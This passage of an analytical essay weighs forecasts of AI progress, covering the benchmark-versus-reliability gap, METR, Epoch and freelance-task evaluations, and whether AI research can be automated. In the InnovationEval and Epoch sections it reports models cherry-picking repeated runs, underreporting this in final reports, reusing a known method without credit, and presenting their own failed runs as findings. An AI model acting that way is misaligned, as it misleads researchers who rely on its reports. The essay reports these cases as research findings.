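| Logs from an AI coding tool such as Cursor | Yes | Yes |

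The first three sources allow growth without deployment in the two weaker senses, because they let a model improve before customers adopt it and without data from its users. For example, the deals of the finance professionals' clients could become practice material without the clients using an AI system. Cursor's logs require deployment, but one product with many users can supply tasks for a model that later works in firms that never used the product.

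So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model needs knowledge from the field, it may not have to wait for wide adoption to get it. A few dozen cooperative firms might provide enough records to teach a model much of what is common to their industry. It would still have to learn each employer's peculiarities from that employer, such as which customers the owner of the kettle shop never refuses. Records can also mislead a model, as happened when Epic's sepsis tool learned from prescriptions that doctors had already written.

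Records are much harder to use for growth without deployment in the strongest sense, in which a model improves without any experiments in the physical or social world. A record shows only what followed from the choice somebody made. A task based on an old acquisition can check whether the model finds the hidden debt that the buyer's accountants found, but not whether the seller would have accepted a lower price, because nobody offered one. A grader might guess well if it has seen thousands of similar deals, but someone has to make a new kind of offer to find out how sellers respond to it.

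## Whether higher scores become dependable work in the field

Even a realistic training task directly produces only a higher score, while employers want work they can depend on. The two camps agree on this more than their public argument suggests. In their joint Asterisk essay of November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor all expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail at ordinary errands. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a standard website. A human travel agent might pick a departure time the customer dislikes, but would not get lost on the website, book nothing and then claim to have bought the ticket.

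Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how much a high score shows. They think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that the tests do a poor job of measuring what people take them to measure. A model could beat every programmer at fixing the real software bugs in SWE-Bench, they think, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that the gap between scores and usefulness is important but treats it as smaller. It expects AI to stop making the Paris kind of mistake within about ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

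### The shared predictions after one year

AI has saturated benchmarks at least as quickly as the essay predicted. The essay named ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, among the tests that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Both camps expected this rapid progress on benchmarks, so these results don't favour either view.

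The Paris prediction is harder to test because it isn't due until 2029 and the authors said only that failure would not surprise them. Even a model that booked flights perfectly would hardly refute that. OpenAI advertises Astra for tedious work such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. But judging by its score on OSWorld 2.0, Astra still fails to complete many ordinary computer tasks.

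Both camps also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, although the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. This third shared prediction has done badly. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture six months after they made it, and proofs of much more famous problems followed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The prediction is still correct only if "independently" is read strictly, because people generally chose the problems and sometimes steered the search. Both camps apparently underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries in subjects where a proof or calculation can settle the question.

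### Separating reliability from accuracy

An AI system that can prove a famous conjecture might still be a poor choice for issuing refunds, because a mathematician needs only one of many attempts to succeed, while a shop needs nearly every attempt to succeed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes two ways an agent could be 70% accurate. It might always succeed at seven tasks out of ten and always fail at the other three, in which case a company could safely give it those seven. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task on any day, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. None of the agent benchmarks his group looked at distinguishes between the two.

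In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They borrowed four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures. A reliable agent should behave the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), cope with small changes in its instructions and surroundings (robustness), know when it has probably failed (predictability), and do little harm when it does fail (safety).

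For one of the consistency measures, they ran each task five times and calculated the agent's success rate on it, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then averaged over all the tasks. The chance of five successes in a row shows what inconsistency means to a customer:

| Success rate on a task | Consistency score | Chance of five successes in a row |
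|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. To test robustness, the researchers had another model reword each task five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates.

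According to Narayanan's keynote, accuracy rose sharply over about two years while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Models had become noticeably better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they had not become much better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse at it. Newer models broke fewer safety rules than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

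Part of this slow progress may come from how the researchers scored consistency. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds 80% of the time is far more useful, but its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36. As models start to solve harder tasks some of the time, the average score drops. The effect is limited because this measure is only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants the correct refund.

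The study is also limited because its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, it used only one agent design for each, and the newest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced by stronger ones. Still, the models' low consistency is a real weakness, and it fits the earlier evidence on RLVR better than it might seem to. Training that turns occasional successes into regular ones should make a model more consistent at the kinds of task it practised, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

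### What an unreliable agent is worth

Reliability matters more when no one checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants because they review the output before using it.

Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write. An AI agent drafts it instead, and the person checks the draft, rewriting it from scratch if it is bad. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time and a check takes 10 minutes, the person spends an average of 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes per report. If a check takes 45 minutes, the average is 63 minutes, which is longer than writing the report without the agent. Raising the agent's success rate to 90% would cut the average to 16 minutes with the quick check, but only to 51 minutes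 with the slow one.

So RLVR works best on tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks where people can most easily tolerate an unreliable agent. Programming is one example. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical work before the model's release, and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That enthusiastic report is not a controlled test, but it comes from early users doing their own work. It would be risky to expect the same experience in a profession where finding a mistake takes nearly as long as doing the job.

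In some settings nobody can check each action in time. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that works 99% of the time falls far short of that target. The joint Asterisk essay accepts that AI may still be unsuitable for such high-assurance uses in 2029.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Some researchers have moved away from benchmarks and now test models on tasks from their own jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave AI agents tasks from an ordinary working week, and the agents failed all of them. The researcher proposes repeating the test regularly to see how fast AI improves.

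Epoch then expanded the exercise to test six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents had to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

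A score of 65% does not mean that the models did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

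The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because the models had improved enough that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. The two lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks, but none of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee. This is a clear case of models scoring high without being able to fully replace employees. But the evidence comes from a few kinds of work at one small research organisation, which wrote the criteria itself. The pass mark is also strict, because a model could save Epoch's staff many hours and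 still fail.

### Freelance projects and a fast-rising low score

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects, which came from 358 freelancers and were worth $600 each on average. They include architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

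When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or about 38. Claude Opus 4.8 automated 8.3% and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%. The newer models also had better supporting software, and some of the gain came from that software.

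Both sides can cite these figures. An agent that fails five jobs out of six is not close to replacing freelancers, and earlier agents failed even more often despite impressive benchmark scores. But a sixfold rise in eight months is much faster than one would expect if progress had to wait for slow feedback from each trade. The evaluators were not clients, so they could judge whether an animation looked professional but not whether it helped the client sell anything.

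Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how dependable a model would be in the field. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, and expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the brief, which is much of what Narayanan means by deciding what to build.

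### METR's harder tasks

Forecasters use METR's time horizons more than any other measurement, but a 50% time horizon requires success only half the time, so it doesn't show what a model can do dependably. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the graph shows progress on software tasks.

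The original set of tasks also became too easy. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained few tasks that long. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this much too conservative.

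*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28.

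*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They generally are, but difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because equal distances on METR's graph do not represent equal gains in ability, there is reason for caution about extending its trend line.

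METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

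The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design may meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would bother to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The ratings depend on the opinions of a few specialists and don't form a scale that could be used to measure a doubling time.

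Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks are both harder and less verifiable, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much each factor lowers performance. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work.

Measuring AI's effect on people at work would avoid some of these problems, but that has become harder too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now run several agents at once on different tasks, so the time they take on each task no longer shows how much AI speeds them up. For AI research, the alternative is to examine a company from the inside, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to do.

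### What a lasting gap would mean

If models in 2029 still score far better on benchmarks than they perform at work, Narayanan and Kapoor would take the gap as a sign that AI needs feedback from the field. Bad tests or incomplete training could also produce that gap.

Bad tests are common. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 for their main results. Models were more accurate on these than on the full set, and also better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had just reached verdicts on four benchmarks and graded three of them as flawed. Such errors can make models look better or worse than they are, but they can't explain everything, because people also found many faults in the work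 itself in Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects.

GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment looks more like a gap in training, because avoiding the mistake required no knowledge of Epoch or its customers. AI companies run such experiments every day, so they could build tasks in which some runs fail because of a bad setting and reward the model for noticing.

A laboratory can also test consistency without any users, by repeating a task five times, rewording the instructions or breaking a tool, and it could include the results in the reward. Rabanser and colleagues recommend designing agents for reliability, and suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them. This is in some tension with Narayanan's claim in the keynote that no laboratory will remove the barriers to economic change, since he includes reliability among them. Laboratories could probably remove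 much of the reliability barrier, although if somebody reorganises a database next year, an agent may fail in ways that no one simulated.

The cluttered chart is a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but did not learn from them what the designers knew about leaving things out. A model might need many rounds of correction from those designers to learn it. But an AI company could pay a few designers for those corrections, so the example is better evidence that models need feedback from practitioners than that they need wide adoption.

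Epoch and the Center for AI Safety also found these shortcomings without deploying anything, by collecting realistic tasks and having people judge the results. An AI company could do the same and then train on the judgements. Forecasters can reasonably expect companies to fix many of the shortcomings that researchers measure this way. They have less reason to expect fixes for failures that nobody has thought to test for, such as Waymo cars honking at each other all night in a parking lot.

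The speed of recent progress doesn't show how much of it came from deployment. Fable and Astra belong to product lines with very many customers, and their developers have not disclosed how much they learned from those customers' use. A more informative experiment would train one copy of a model further on laboratory tasks alone and another copy on records of its own work for several employers, with the same amount of computing for each. Both copies would then work for a new employer for some months. If the laboratory-trained copy did as well as the other, it would be hard to argue that dependable work requires deployment.

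## Whether AI research is itself a checkable task

That experiment would matter less if an AI company could automate its own research. A model that was bad at running sales campaigns might still be good at inventing training methods, and one of those methods might let its successors learn sales from a few examples. If practice on checkable tasks doesn't transfer directly to other work, the forecasters' argument depends on this kind of automated research. It can work only if a company can tell, inside its own laboratory, whether a piece of AI research has succeeded.

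Some AI research is easy to check. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Timing the code is enough to score this work, as long as a program also confirms that the code still does the same calculation. Choosing a new research direction is at the other extreme, and Newsroom America gives it as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

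### Mathematics as a preview

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The proofs of famous conjectures were a large part of the reason he changed his mind. He argues that the kind of work AI already does well in mathematics will be more valuable in AI research. Testing thousands of minor changes to a training recipe could be very useful, even if nobody has a theory of why the good ones work, whereas working through thousands of minor conjectures adds little to mathematics.

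His main example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Its central mechanism, attention, was already known, and other researchers had seen that it could help a network handle long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. A system that had read this work and kept trying combinations might have found the design sooner.

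The result would also have been easy to check, since the goal was to beat the best existing translation programs. But the example relies on hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas to combine and did not know which combinations would work. How quickly an automated researcher would have found the transformer depends on how many wrong combinations it would have had to test first, and on the resources each test would have taken.

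Patel also cites AI companies' heavy use of their own models. The 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI rather than the value of that work. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

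In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely accepts a reader's objection that people who use AI at work every day see nothing like what he describes. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 is also far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, including many that nobody specifically worked on. Patel expects automated researchers to compress a comparable amount of progress into a single year, so AI that is good at the narrow task of improving models would produce models that are better at most other tasks too.

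### Choosing a metric that cannot be gamed

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that a model can't raise by cheating, and that takes data and environments. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied that AI research already has good measures of success. One is the loss on held-out text, which measures how well a model predicts text that its developer kept out of training. Others are how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how soon a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He said these measures do not depend on any particular method of building AI.

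They are harder to game than most benchmarks, but each has a weakness as a guide for automated research. Held-out loss would have shown almost none of the gain from RLVR, since o1 is much more capable than GPT-4o but has about the same pretraining loss. An automated researcher that looked only at loss would have had little reason to invent RLVR.

ARC-AGI-3, which uses unseen games, comes close to Patel's test. GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered it, but Epoch still would not have accepted any of Astra's work without revision. Wu could reasonably say that a good measure becomes less reliable once companies start competing on it.

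The relativity test would be hard to fake if the old text were free of later material, but for now a model would presumably fail it every time. A test that every model fails can't show a researcher which changes help, just as GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight failed attempts. The test would therefore be useful for recognising a great advance, but not for finding the small ones that lead to it.

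Patel's other argument is that good methods tend to be general even when their inventors had a narrow aim. The transformer was built for translation but is also excellent at predicting text and generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them in many fields. If the pattern continues, imperfect scores may be good enough for choosing methods. However, these are the famous successes, and researchers have also devised many tricks that improved one benchmark and nothing else. Reasoning training also spread beyond mathematics partly because companies built new environments for other work, which is the labour Wu described.

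Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, spent up to about $100,000 on computing to compare public pretraining datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially. People who know only machine learning can do that work, so automated researchers might be able to do it too.

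That reply is strong for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, which now takes more of the leading companies' computing. Reinforcement learning data consists of tasks and graders, and AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to help write them. An automated machine-learning researcher could replace those experts only if it did much better than the AI reviewer that missed most of the errors in BIRD.

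### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

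METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index of general capability. How large the speed-up looks depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
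| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, the main estimate means it rose by about 19 in the latest year. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

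METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The main estimate is that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, Anthropic would now be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

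Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

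The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

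The index consists of checkable tasks, which limits what a rise in it can prove. Benchmark progress would speed up even if AI were only good at helping to build models that do well on benchmarks. METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and Lorica (2026) makes the same reservation in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But the forecasters only need the index to include enough of the skills of AI research for the next round of improvement to be faster. That condition is much easier to meet than one requiring the index to measure skill at something like running a hospital.

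### Another reading of the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, which would explain the speed-up without AI systems contributing to the research. On Epoch's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

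This would be a problem for the forecasters, because although RLVR would still have doubled the pace of progress, the doubling would be a single gain from adopting a method and would not lead to further acceleration. METR partly agrees about late 2025, but its view that AI causes most of the speed-up today rests on evidence it was not allowed to publish, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two explanations. The next year or two of data should help distinguish them, because the index would rise along a new straight line after a one-off change but curve upwards if progress were self-reinforcing.

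### Whole research projects

A faster company doesn't necessarily have AI that can do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which Epoch AI used to test that ability more directly. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that introduced SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a method of their own that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

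Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and for tricks outside the rules, the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have reached that by copying methods already available to it. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Suppose a useless method leaves a model's true score at 50%, and chance typically moves the result of a run by about 1 point either way. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5% on average, even though the method did not help. Both models acknowledged this in their notes. Fable 5 wrote that its repeat runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing.

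So even a research task with a clear numerical score can reward work that discovers nothing. In this case the fault is fairly easy to fix, because someone other than the model can rerun the finished method from new random starting points, though this takes computing power. In the same example, a company would need about 16 runs with the method and 16 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 1 point by the usual statistical standard, and about 63 of each for a gain of half a point.

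Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Since these models did not have to think of the idea, Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is also a bottleneck. InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, and its budget was tiny by a leading company's standards. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

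Kapoor's group at Princeton used people as judges instead of a score. A Nature article, which 虎嗅网 carries in Chinese, describes the test. A system built on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

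The system ran hundreds of experiments within days without getting stuck, and it caught its own fabrications. Unlike the models in InnovationEval, it didn't game its tests. But its judgement was weak. It settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also finished with much of its time and computing budget unused. Some other researchers think software that supervised the system more tightly would solve part of the problem, and Kapoor's group is still improving its own supervising software.

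An earlier system had seemed to do better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Kapoor considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially in AI research, and reviewers generally have less time and less knowledge of the exact question than authors who have spent months on it. But authors may be hard on work that differs from their own, and the two papers are a very small sample.

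In these tests, the models failed more in judgement and honesty than in coding, which fits METR's recent finding that models are worse at designing tests of AI than at writing programs. The failures suggest that people were still supplying something essential. They do not contradict a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because an AI that cannot finish a project alone can still make a human researcher much faster.

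### Computing power for experiments

Even if a company can check every result, it has to run the experiments first. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the second has sped up, researchers must now be improving methods three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

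Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty at each step and gets a range of 4 to 9 times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner when research is faster, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

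The formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing, with diminishing returns. A different assumption fits the same evidence. Suppose a quarter of a research project's time used to go on waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the other three quarters:

| Labour speeds up by | Research speeds up by, if labour can replace computing | Research speeds up by, if the wait is fixed |
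|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.0 times |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer at about the level that Cotra estimates for today, but they differ enormously later on. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing rules out only the strictest theories, in which scarce computing would already have cancelled the benefit. Computing could still become the limit somewhat later, and he always found that more plausible. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed.

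Davidson also points out that some new methods may only work, or only show their value, in very large training runs. Researchers could not find these methods by testing more small models, no matter how many automated researchers helped them.

The same problem affects training an AI to be a better researcher. GRPO needs many attempts at each task. If each attempt were a project on the scale of InnovationEval, a single group of 64 would take 192,000 GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek used for all of R1's reinforcement learning. Beam's entire reinforcement learning budget would cover about 2,400 such projects, or 37 groups. In Patel's earlier terms, AI research on this scale is checkable but hardly grindable. A company would probably start with projects a thousand times smaller and run millions of them. The model would then learn what improves very small models, and someone would have to test how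 often those lessons hold for large ones.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, hosted by Patel (2026), that each new model catches up with people in some respects but is then held back by its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work. A model that can write far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive. Schulman thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) likewise argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

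### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the question in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also hosted by Patel (2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said 10 to 20%, though Patel's summary gives his estimate as about 20%.

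Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of processors and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Its AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which makes the AI better at finding further improvements, until the loop has produced perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would run that far. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data to disappear fairly quickly after progress accelerates.

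Two people could agree about the first of these steps and still differ this much. For illustration, if they both see an 80% chance of automating AI research before 2029, the one who sees a 65% chance that an explosion soon follows would put the chance of both events at 52%. The one who sees a 25% chance would put it at 20%. Better evidence that AI can do research, such as a high score on InnovationEval, would therefore not resolve their disagreement, because it bears mostly on the first step.

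A software-only singularity is also almost exactly the strongest form of growth without deployment, since by definition it uses little new data from the world. Erdil's estimate for it is low, but he does not hold the normal-technology view. His median date for full automation is 2040, decades earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. On his view, the extra years could go into building more data centres and collecting more data, and customers would probably pay for much of both.

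Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, who took part in the earlier discussion with Schulman, suggested that automated research might produce models that are extremely good at anything that can be put into a benchmark or an environment, but that a gap between the simulation and the real task might persist. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. If it did happen, a company could learn little about the gap from its internal scores and would have to deploy the models to find out.
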